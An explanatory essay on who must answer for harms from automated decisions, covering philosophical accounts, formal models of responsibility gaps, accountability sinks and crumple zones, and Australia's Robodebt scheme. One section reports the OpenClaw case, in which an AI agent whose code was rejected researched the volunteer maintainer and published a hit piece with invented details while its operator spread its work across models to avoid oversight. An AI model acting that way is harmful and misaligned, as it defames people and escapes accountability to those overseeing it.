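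Kiener's driver did everything his duty required. If that duty was to drive carefully, he has no unmet reason left to answer for. Kiener replies that the driver's precautions were meant to keep people safe, and that the result still fell short of that purpose. This stretches Gardner's idea, which concerns reasons that people fail to act on. Kiener doesn't claim to have proved the point. He offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but we might expect it only because a decent person would feel terrible and want to speak to the family.

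Gardner's idea fits the careful council better than it fits the driver. The council's duty is to pay people what they are entitled to, not just to try hard to pay them. It hasn't paid the care worker, so its original reason to pay her still applies, and the next best thing is to pay her now and explain the delay.

A demand for answers can feel like an accusation, particularly to an officer who spent half an hour on the file and wrote two letters. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues for ways of responding without blame to people who cause harm by accident, and draws on tort law and restorative justice. The council could tell its officer that it has no complaint about her work and wants her account because the claimant is owed one.

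### Several causes of one stopped payment

A lorry has one driver, but many people build, test, sell, buy and use a piece of software. Kiener argues that spreading the causes among them doesn't make them any less answerable.

Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each assassin could say that the victim would have died anyway, but if that excused one, it would excuse both. Kiener takes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman the point that a person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too. Each assassin is fully responsible, though neither is solely responsible. Similarly, if the old household record and the new bank-card record in the council's case would each have been enough to stop the payment, neither supplier can excuse its error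 by pointing to the other's.

By contrast, if the council had planned a backup check for the following night that would also have flagged the care worker, the makers of that check did not cause the stop, because it never ran. At least on Kiener's condition, they have nothing to answer for in her case.

More often, several causes lead to harm only in combination. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

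Under the philosopher Sara Bernstein's proposal, Carol and Dan are each responsible in proportion to what they contributed. She notes that the proportions depend on what causation is. If causing something means supplying the energy for it, an assassin whose bullet was enough on its own contributed more than one who needed a partner. If it means making a difference, the one who needed a partner contributed more, because where either bullet would have killed, neither made a difference. Kiener can leave this unsettled, since a person either is answerable or isn't. A large contribution may strengthen someone's duty to answer, or make it right to ask her before the others, but a small one doesn't cancel the duty. He also thinks that each contributor answers for the whole outcome, since a death can't be divided into shares.

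Nearly everyone also meets the other half of Kiener's condition. He assumes that everyone who develops or uses a system shares a general duty to guard against its usual risks. Engineers also have a specific duty to build in fail-safes, testers to try unusual cases, users to stay alert, and executives to give safety enough weight against profit. Kiener calls the result "responsibility abundance".

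### Thirty people to ask

When many people could be answerable, it is impractical to hold them all answerable, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Suppose that in the original case 30 people at the council, the provider and the data supplier were answerable to each of the 1,176 people whose support stopped wrongly. Between them, they would have to give 35,280 explanations. At ten minutes each, these would take 5,880 hours, more than three years of full-time work. The care worker would receive 30 explanations and would have to piece together for herself what had happened.

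When no one was at fault, Kiener proposes that someone suitably placed take responsibility by declaring that others may hold her answerable. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener can reply that this person was already answerable, and that her declaration only gives up the complaint that others have singled her out unfairly.

Goetze reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone was already answerable in the ordinary sense. When a child breaks something, we expect the parents to apologise, explain and put things right, although they didn't control the child. Goetze thinks the makers and users of automated systems are similarly entangled with what their systems do, so they should explain the decisions, apologise for mistakes and correct them. If they can't explain how a system decides, they should replace it.

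The dilemma is milder for the care worker than Kiener suggests. His examples concern individuals, but the council stopped her payment and only the council can restart it, so asking the council first is not arbitrary. The council can collect what the 30 people know and give her a single answer.

### Shoemaker's opposing view

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable at all. In a review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) explains that Shoemaker distinguishes three sorts of responsibility. Attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns her judgement, and accountability concerns her regard for other people. (Accountability here means being open to anger or gratitude, not having to report to a forum.) To be answerable, a person must have weighed reasons for and against, so that one can sensibly ask why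 she did this instead of that. On this view, the lorry driver has no judgement to defend, because he did not choose to hit a child instead of missing one and has no reason to drive differently tomorrow.

*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012) defends a unified account of responsibility against Shoemaker's three-way division. But according to Kiener, Smith and Shoemaker both tie answerability to judgement, so Kiener's own view is unusual.

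Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "answering". Kiener defines it as giving one's justifying reasons, but he allows that sometimes the driver need only acknowledge what happened or apologise. Shoemaker could agree that the driver should do both, but not call it answering.

They disagree less about the council than about the driver, because stopping a payment is a judgement. The care worker can ask why the council stopped her support instead of continuing it until somebody had reached her, which is the sort of question Shoemaker's account requires. The careful council can reasonably reply that it wrote twice and waited a month, but it must give that reply. On either view, an organisation that makes a decision about someone is answerable for it, whether or not it did anything wrong.

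The two views differ on people further from the decision. Suppose an engineer at the provider wrote code that worked as she intended and never saw the care worker's file. Kiener would have her answer for the stopped payment because she contributed to it, while Shoemaker's account would have her answer only for her own judgements, such as her choice of data. Shoemaker's view seems better for the engineer, who can't tell the care worker anything about the case that the council couldn't. But the council can't decently use the same view to claim that it has nothing to do with the loss.

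Those who believe there is a responsibility gap could still say that nobody is to blame. Kiener replies that a lack of responsibility is a gap only if there is a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and we don't call that a gap. If people who suffer harm can reliably get answers, he doubts that they also need someone to blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. This is persuasive about blame, but the care worker also needs money for her rent, and answerability alone doesn't oblige anyone to pay it.

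### Three checkers and a vote

A council worried about gaps might add more people to each decision. Suppose Asha, Bill and Cara examine each flag in that order, each knowing the earlier votes. The payment stops if at least two approve the flag. All three approve the care worker's flag.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give an exact definition of responsibility for such sequences. It develops the familiar thought that you are responsible only for what you could have prevented. Someone is *counterfactually responsible* for a bad outcome if the outcome happened and, given what everyone before her had done, she had an option that would have prevented it whatever everyone after her did. The definition therefore holds earlier acts fixed, but requires a guarantee against all possible later ones. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three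 votes and γ means that the payment continues, Bill is responsible when γ is false and

∃v₂ ∀v₃ γ(v₁, v₂, v₃)

is true for the vote v₁ that Asha actually cast. In words, there was a vote Bill could have cast that would have kept the payment going however Cara voted.

In the 3–0 vote, Asha could have refused, but Bill and Cara might still have approved, so she could not have guaranteed a rejection. Bill voted when there was already one approval, and if he had refused, Cara could have supplied the second. By Cara's turn there were two approvals, so her vote could not change the outcome. Nobody is therefore counterfactually responsible, although all three approved.

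When the vote is 2–1, the answer depends on who refused. The table compares the definition with two simpler tests. The first is whether a different vote would have changed the result if everyone else's votes, including later ones, had stayed the same. The second is only whether a person helped cause the stop.

| Asha, Bill, Cara | Could have guaranteed that the payment continued | Could have changed the result, with the other votes fixed | Helped to cause the stop |
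|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Nobody | Nobody | All three |
| Yes, yes, no | Nobody | Asha and Bill | Asha and Bill |
| Yes, no, yes | Cara | Asha and Cara | Asha and Cara |
| No, yes, yes | Bill and Cara | Bill and Cara | Bill and Cara |

The last column uses the test for causes described earlier. In the second row, Asha's and Bill's approvals are enough together, but neither would be enough alone. In the unanimous vote the same is true of every pair, so all three people are causes. Kiener's categories don't quite fit this vote, since no single approval was sufficient or necessary, but his reasoning still applies. All three had a duty to guard against wrongly stopped payments. If the care worker asks Asha why she approved, the fact that two colleagues agreed with her is not a reason.

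Counterfactual responsibility is therefore a poor guide to who must answer for a mistake. It is more useful for showing who could have prevented it, and under the two-out-of-three rule, sometimes nobody could have.

The result is different if any checker can veto the stop. The payment then ends only if all three approve, so any one of them could have prevented this by refusing. All three are therefore responsible, and there is no gap. But Jiang and Naumov count this as a defect too, which they call diffusion. When several people could each have prevented something, they may blame each other afterwards, or each may rely on the others to step in. For example, Asha may approve a doubtful flag because she expects Cara to catch it.

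The opposite rule, under which any one checker can stop the payment, produces the strangest results. Jiang and Naumov discuss a real example from many American states, where a prisoner facing execution gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might have refused too, and the governor could not overrule the board. Neither is therefore counterfactually responsible, even though the board's refusal was enough to deny him clemency. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that other definitions would hold the board responsible, and those definitions seem clearly better in this case.

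*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), another paper by Jiang and Naumov, asks who could have guaranteed that *somebody* would be responsible. In the council's unanimous vote, both Asha and Bill could have. If Asha had refused, the payment could have stopped only if Bill and Cara both approved, so either of them could have prevented that. If Bill had refused, the decision would have rested with Cara. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a fixed number of people each act once, in order, someone is always responsible at some level, if not for the harm then for the gap in responsibility, or for the gap above that one.

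They give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer. Similarly, the head of benefits is responsible for the lack of anyone to answer claimants if she could have given someone that job and didn't.

The three checkers can vote in only eight ways, so gaps are easy to look for by hand. Thirty people each making a yes-or-no choice can vote in more than a billion ways. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a procedure for diffusion is Π₂-complete and that checking it for gaps is Π₃-complete. Computer scientists don't expect any method for solving such problems to stay fast as the number of participants grows. A council that wants to know who could have prevented a mistake would do better to keep its procedure simple.

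### What a single owner would and wouldn't solve

The simplest procedure is for Asha and Bill to advise and Cara to decide. Then Cara alone is counterfactually responsible for every wrong stop, with no gap or diffusion of responsibility. Braham and van Hees (2018) prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that an organisation needs something like this procedure to avoid both gaps and diffusion entirely.

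On a different test, someone is responsible for a feature of an outcome if she helped to cause it and had another option that would have made her less likely to contribute to it. She need not have been able to guarantee anything. On this test, all three checkers are responsible after the unanimous vote, as long as each thought her vote might matter.

A *void* is a feature of the outcome for which nobody is responsible. Responsibility is *fragmented* when different people are responsible for different features. Suppose a panel can continue the care worker's payment, halve it or stop it. Its three members each choose a different option, and the chair, who voted to stop it, breaks the tie. The member who voted to halve it shares responsibility for the care worker's loss of money, because voting to continue would have made it less likely. But she isn't responsible for the panel's rejection of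 the milder cut, since she voted for it. The chair is responsible for both the loss and the rejection of the milder cut, while the member who voted to continue isn't responsible for the loss.

Braham and van Hees show that if a procedure can never produce either a void or fragmentation, one person, whom they call a dictator, must be able to force any outcome she likes. The proof assumes at least three possible outcomes, so it doesn't cover a vote only on whether to stop or continue. But councils usually have other options, such as reducing a payment or asking for more evidence.

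They would rather accept fragmentation than voids or a dictator. Voids could let managers escape responsibility after a disaster such as the gas leak at Bhopal. A dictator loses the benefit of other people's knowledge and holds too much power. Fragmentation also has drawbacks, because the people who contributed can argue endlessly about how much each is responsible for.

A council can name a single owner for its automated decisions without making that person a dictator, because the theorem concerns who decides, and an owner's main job would be to answer for the decisions. The council could appoint someone to receive the care worker's complaint, find out why each person acted as they did, give her one reply and restore the payment if the decision was wrong. Asha, Bill and Cara could go on voting, and their responsibility would remain as fragmented as before, but the care worker wouldn't have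 to sort it out.

The owner would need enough power to do this. If she couldn't reverse a stop or make the checkers explain themselves, she would be in the same position as the person on the complaints line, except that she would also get the blame. Her appointment would not excuse anyone else. If the care worker learned that Asha had approved the flag without reading it, Asha would still owe the care worker an apology, and the owner could not apologise on Asha's behalf.

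## How responsibility gets lost among people, firms and software

The care worker can turn to an owner like this only if the council appoints one. Otherwise she has to hope someone at the council, the provider or the data supplier comes forward. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that people in computerised societies would come forward less and less often, because they couldn't tell who was to blame or preferred to avoid blame. Cooper and colleagues have updated the four barriers behind her warning for machine learning.

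### The four barriers

The first is the problem of *many hands*. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to find the one whose mistake caused the harm. Nissenbaum was thinking of companies in which nobody makes all the decisions, and of programs that depend on other programs and on hardware. Machine learning adds to the problem because developers often start from a general-purpose model that a large technology company has already trained. Suppose the provider took a ready-made model for matching names and addresses, which its maker had tested on shops' mailing lists. A wrong match on a mailing list sends a household two catalogues, but in the council's system it can cost somebody her rent money. Perhaps the maker should have warned against such uses, or the provider should have tested the model for this one. The council may not know that the model exists. Cooper and colleagues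 still regard tracing this kind of harm as a technical problem that people can solve.

Another barrier is the habit of calling errors *bugs*, as if they were natural hazards of any large program. What counts as unavoidable changes over time. Once a tool can catch a certain kind of error, a programmer who leaves it in is being careless. Machine learning has made it easier to see errors as unavoidable, because some do come with the method. Developers even distrust a model that is 100% accurate on its training data, since it has probably fitted those examples too closely to work well on new ones. People can then easily treat a particular error rate as unavoidable, although developers and others chose the data, the threshold and the problem.

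People can also use the computer as a *scapegoat*. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helped to cause the death but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues add that people can now blame mathematics too. When journalists reported that a risk-assessment tool made by the American company Northpointe was biased, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which its tool showed no bias. The definitions do conflict, but somebody still had to choose between them. Developers also often blame chance when training the same model on the same data in a different order changes how well it detects tumours, but they decide how many versions to train and which one to sell.

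The last barrier is *ownership without liability*, in which a company openly claims the software as its property but refuses responsibility for the harm it does. The provider could turn away an outside auditor on the grounds that the score is a trade secret, and could use its contract to deny liability for any decision based on the score. Cooper and colleagues mention a variation in which the maker blames the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

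### "It was a bug" and "it met its error rate"

A developer can switch between these excuses. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If a patient complains about a missed tumour, the engineers can say that the system performed as promised. If she replies that this doesn't explain her case, they can call it a bug.

The provider could do the same in the council's case. Suppose the council discovers the lodger's record and asks for an explanation. The provider replies that an old record slipped through, that all software has bugs, and that it has corrected this one. The council then asks how many other claimants have old records, and the provider replies that the score wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, as the contract allows, so there is nothing to fix.

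Both replies can be true. The care worker's flag came from a bad record, and it was also one of the 1,176 wrong flags that the contract permitted. The provider should therefore look for the same bug in other cases, and the council should be able to say who accepted the expected error rate and why.

Suppose the provider looked into the 1,176 wrong flags and found that 400 came from household records that nobody had confirmed for two years. Ignoring those records would reduce wrong flags from 3% to about 2% of correct claims, so the 3% rate was avoidable. But some of the 640 correct flags probably came from old records too. Since 640 is exactly 80% of the overpaid claims, the minimum the contract requires, losing even one would put the provider in breach. The contract the council wrote therefore gives the provider a good commercial reason to keep using the unconfirmed records.

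### Accountability sinks

Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), uses the term *accountability sink* for a system in which an organisation delegates decisions to a complex rule book or a set of standard procedures. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes him as saying that for a sink to work, "it has to break a link" between the person affected by a decision and the operation of the system. Its example is a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff to save money. A guest arrives to find her room isn't ready. The clerk can offer her a voucher but not a room, and the executive who made the cuts never hears about it.

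A single clerk with a rule book is enough to create an accountability sink, even without a computer. The council's complaints line is a sink if the staff who answer it can only apologise and promise to raise the matter with the provider.

Organisations sometimes have good reasons to ignore what people tell them. If any sufficiently determined caller could get her payment restored, the council would end up favouring the most persistent people, and officers could do favours for their friends. But the care worker wants to correct one of the council's facts, not get an exception to its rules, and the council can take corrections seriously while staying strict about exceptions.

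Refunding the claimant wouldn't necessarily remove the sink either. The council could refund everyone who complained, much as the hotel gives its guest a voucher, without ever telling the provider about the old records. The score would then keep flagging people for the same reason.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure even though she had little control over it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person absorbs the impact and the system is protected.

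Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters and skimped on valve testing. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

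Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the pilots had raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The plane tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

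According to Elish, the way regulators certify autopilots makes this outcome likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and American rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft. If the autopilot meets its standard and the plane still crashes, only the pilot is left to blame. The council has set up much the same arrangement. The score counts as working correctly as long as it meets the contract, and the officer has the final say on every flag, so on paper a wrongly stopped payment can only be her mistake.

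People in a crumple zone can be partly to blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her properly, and the car's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down, possibly at a television programme. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the driver. The driver may well have been careless, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely needs help and taking over at the last second, which people are known to do badly.

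Elish also gives a case in which no crumple zone formed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents. The machine wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians delivered it again. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had established that the software was at fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that crumple zones are most likely straight after a widely reported accident. An organisation that announces the cause within a week is therefore quite likely to name the wrong person.

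### Too little blame and too much

In an accountability sink, the person affected by a decision can't find anyone who will answer for it, whereas in a crumple zone she quickly finds someone, but it is the wrong person, or at least not the only one who should answer.

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the council wrongly stopped 1,176 payments. The council announces that an officer approved the flags without proper checks, and suspends her. The announcement is accurate but incomplete. It gives the care worker a name and an admission of fault at last, but the officer can't tell the care worker about the lodger, and didn't choose the 3% or the two minutes. The officer's replacement will have the same two minutes, and the newspaper may stop asking about the contract because it has an answer.

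The crumple zone is unfair to the officer, and in one respect it is also worse for the care worker than the complaints line. On the complaints line she at least knows that nobody has answered her, but the officer's suspension may convince her that somebody has.

A council can easily leave complaints to its complaints line while they arrive one at a time, then blame an officer once they become a scandal. Requiring a human to approve every decision does little to prevent this. Claimants can then speak to a person, but if she has no time or information to review the decisions, the requirement mainly lets the council blame her for them.

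### Can accountability be impossible?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, institutions and software make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries, unless the arrangement changes. They call this *constitutive unaccountability*. Nissenbaum's term "barrier", by contrast, suggests something that people could remove with enough effort.

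They build on the philosopher John Searle's idea that some roles exist only because an institution creates them. Even a capable employee can't act as a company director until the company makes her one. Likewise, nobody can be accountable in an arrangement that leaves no one able to play the actor's role. If the council's contract gave it no right to see the reasons for a flag, its helpline staff couldn't tell the care worker about the lodger. Training them to be kinder and keeping the line open until midnight wouldn't fix this, and the council would have to change the contract.

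To find out which conditions cause responsibility to get lost, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, seven legal and seven focused on AI's social side). They sorted 563 passages into 20 conditions in nine categories, and turned each condition into a question that an auditor could ask about a real system. They then tried the questions on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers.

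| Category | Conditions | Found in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of actors | Responsibility spreads within an organisation; it spreads between organisations; agents or models create further agents or models; powerful firms escape the rules | All four |
| No possible sanction | The actor is not a legal person; it is not a natural person; people simply assert that nobody can punish it | All three |
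| Gaps in regulation | The law is unclear; practitioners don't engage with existing standards | Both |
| Opaque systems | Nobody can explain an output; nobody can trace a harm to its source | Both |
| Moral incapacity | The actor can't understand consequences or learn from them | Yes |
| Oversight falling behind | The system is too fast or complex to oversee; oversight decays as staff and models change | Both |
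| Displaced accountability | People shift the blame; they defer to the system; they treat it as a person; the person formally responsible lacks authority | All except deferring to the system |
| Ideology | People describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern | Not detected |
| Economic pressure | Profit or speed comes before accountability | Not detected |

The interviews revealed problems that scholars had missed. Lack of contact with existing standards came up in 20 interview passages and in none of the papers. Writing new standards won't achieve much if practitioners haven't heard of the existing ones. Scholars discussed the claim that AI is too complex to govern far more than practitioners did, in 27 passages compared with four.

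Nguyen and colleagues also find that the conditions reinforce each other. For example, commercial secrecy makes systems opaque, and opacity makes them harder to oversee. The researchers kept eight such links, each supported by at least three passages. These passages record what writers and interviewees believe, so the links show how experts think accountability fails. Nobody has yet measured how often it fails in those ways. The study interviewed people who work on AI, not people like the care worker, and it doesn't ask to whom an actor should answer, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge.

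### The agent that attacked a volunteer

The OpenClaw case began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. Its rules require a human who understands any new code to take part in submitting it. After the rejection, the agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. It later posted an apology and continued submitting code to other projects.

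At first nobody knew who was running the agent. Activity records that Shambaugh later analysed show that it worked around the clock for 59 hours and that the attack appeared eight hours in. OpenClaw has no central operator who can switch such agents off, and its licence disclaims all liability. Nguyen and colleagues consider the case unusual because the software was the only visible actor. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked to its blog instead of his account.

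The operator came forward anonymously after six days. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in a further post, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" and denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator's usual instructions were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

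Somebody eventually gave an account, which Shambaugh could read but not verify. It didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack, and he couldn't press an anonymous person for the reason. In Bovens's terms, there was some information, little debate and no consequence beyond embarrassment without a real name attached.

The count of 17 conditions out of 20 is less impressive than it looks, because any software would meet three of them. OpenClaw is not a legal person, a natural person or a being that can learn from punishment, but the same is true of the council's fraud score and of a spreadsheet.

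Nguyen and colleagues also switch between actors in their answers. They find that the person formally responsible lacks the authority to intervene, because OpenClaw has no central off switch. OpenClaw's developers do lack that authority, but the operator could send this agent instructions at any time, and its account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. They also find that users could not clearly tell the agent from a human, since it had a human-sounding name and a personal blog. Yet Shambaugh rejected its code because he recognised it as an AI, and the agent complained in its post that he discriminated against AI agents.

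Nguyen and colleagues admit that they tested only one system, using three public sources, and that they chose what they describe as the most autonomous agent system on public record. That choice made a high score likely. It would be more informative to ask the 20 questions about a system whose owner is known, such as a bank's credit score, and see whether the answers differ.

### Lowering the barriers or changing the arrangement

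The disagreement with Cooper and colleagues is fairly narrow. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a scale. At one end are problems that an organisation can solve with existing measures, such as naming a person responsible for a system. In the middle are problems that require new rules or incentives, which the firms that benefit from the present ones will resist. Accountability is impossible only at the far end, because software can't feel remorse or suffer punishment. Nguyen and colleagues accept that Nissenbaum's four barriers all lie where change is possible.

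The impossibility of holding software accountable matters only to someone who wants the software itself to answer for a decision. The council in the care worker's case has always had an address, a budget and the power to restore her payment. An unknown person running an agent at home is a much better example of a missing actor, though that person was missing only because nobody had to register the agent. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he feared starting a witch hunt. He wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners.

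Cooper and colleagues offer some evidence that barriers to accountability can be overcome. Many computer scientists came to expect developers to correct for discrimination by algorithms, and worked on methods for doing so, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or the inevitable result of biased data. An excuse can therefore lose its force within a profession, although better methods don't by themselves give anyone an answer. For harms with many contributors, Cooper and colleagues also recommend strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest much the same where software can't be held to account. Strict liability would get the care worker compensation, but not necessarily an explanation.

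In a second mistake involving Shambaugh, the news site Ars Technica covered the attack on him in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Like MJ Rathbun, the tool could not answer for itself. But in this case readers knew who had published the article, and the publisher had a reputation to lose.

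## Three welfare systems that accused the wrong people, and who answered

A government agency also has a name, an address and a reputation to lose. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, people wrongly accused by a benefits agency could usually tell which agency had accused them. But they waited years for an answer, and some are still waiting for compensation in December 2026.

### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

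From July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It became known as Robodebt, and Vredenburgh's Australian example comes from it. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Department of Human Services took people's incomes from tax records and spread them evenly across the fortnights of a period, often a year. Software then compared these averages with what each person had declared. Anyone whose figures differed had to explain why. If they couldn't, the department treated the average as their real income and calculated a debt from it.

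The flaw was that Australian benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in all, and then stops work to study. In the second half she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and correctly declares no income. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400 a fortnight.

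Robodebt would spread her A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, averaging A$1,000 in each. That is A$600 over the limit, so the scheme would calculate her fortnightly benefit as A$200 instead of A$500. Over 13 fortnights the difference comes to A$3,900, and the 10% penalty would raise the demand to A$4,290. The tax office has her yearly income right and she has declared her fortnightly income correctly, so she owes nothing.

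Deanna Amato, whose test case made the government concede, had followed the same pattern, working for six months and then studying. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the royal commission on the scheme, writes in Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, below 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income across the year. The assumption behind the averages was therefore false for nearly everyone with earnings.

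The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Nobody has established how many had been overpaid. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) reported an error rate of 20% in early 2017, or about 4,000 of the 20,000 notices sent each week. The share of debts without a legal basis was much higher. By the department's count, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system by late January 2017 had debts based on averages. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared such debts invalid where no other evidence supported them.

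### What people could ask the department

Before Robodebt, officers used mismatches with tax records to pick about 20,000 files a year for review. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, people had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reported the Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that the system had "effectively shifted complex fact finding" from the department to the individual.

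It was also hard for people to ask questions. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. Some people logged in and truthfully confirmed their yearly income, without any warning that the department would average it and bill them. Others had moved house and never saw the letter. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that it would use averages for most of them.

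People who complained in public took a further risk. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and the commission called this an abuse of power.

### Who could have stopped Robodebt

Officials at Human Services designed the scheme. A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and had lawyers who doubted from the start that averaging was legal. The table lists some of the chances to stop the scheme.

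| When | Who had the chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February to March 2015 | Scott Morrison, minister for social services and later prime minister | He signed a document noting that the law would have to change, then took to Cabinet a proposal that denied this |
| December 2016 | Tudge | The main welfare sector body wrote to him about the false debts, and the scheme carried on |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman | Officials misled him, and he reported that the debts were accurate on the available information |
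| By May 2017 | Human Services | A tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, and the department went on using it |
| August 2018 | Social Services | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and nobody had the draft finalised |
| September 2019 | The government | Its chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, rejected averaging without further evidence, and the government gave it up two months later |

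The tribunal is the most instructive of these. A person who appealed to it could get her debt overturned, so it had real power over her case. But Human Services corrected the individual debts and ignored the tribunal's reasoning. It also didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher tier, which would have heard the cases in public, as The Canberra Times reported. The first tier didn't publish its decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn that somebody had already won.

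The department tried a similar approach when Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, recalculating her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging. A person who mainly wants to be rid of a debt has little reason to refuse such an offer. Amato's case ended when the court declared her debt invalid, with the government's consent.

### Findings and payments in Australia

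In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission later obtained documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly exceeds their powers and harms someone.

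The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and in June 2026 the court set aside the first settlement and approved the new one. The misfeasance claim never went to trial, so no court has ruled on the officials themselves. The judge said that proving what individual officials knew would have been the risky part, while holding the government liable for their actions would have been "smooth sailing". That fits the view that an organisation still has to answer for work it hands to others.

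The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, but later ruled on them, as Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”* recounts. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services in 2015 and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*, it referred neither to prosecutors, because key admissions they and others made to the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. A prosecution might never have obtained those admissions. ACOSS (2026), the welfare body that had warned Tudge, said the findings would be devastating for the people harmed.

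The two inquiries also disagree about Morrison. The royal commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. The anti-corruption commission cleared him of corruption and blamed the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Both could be right, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

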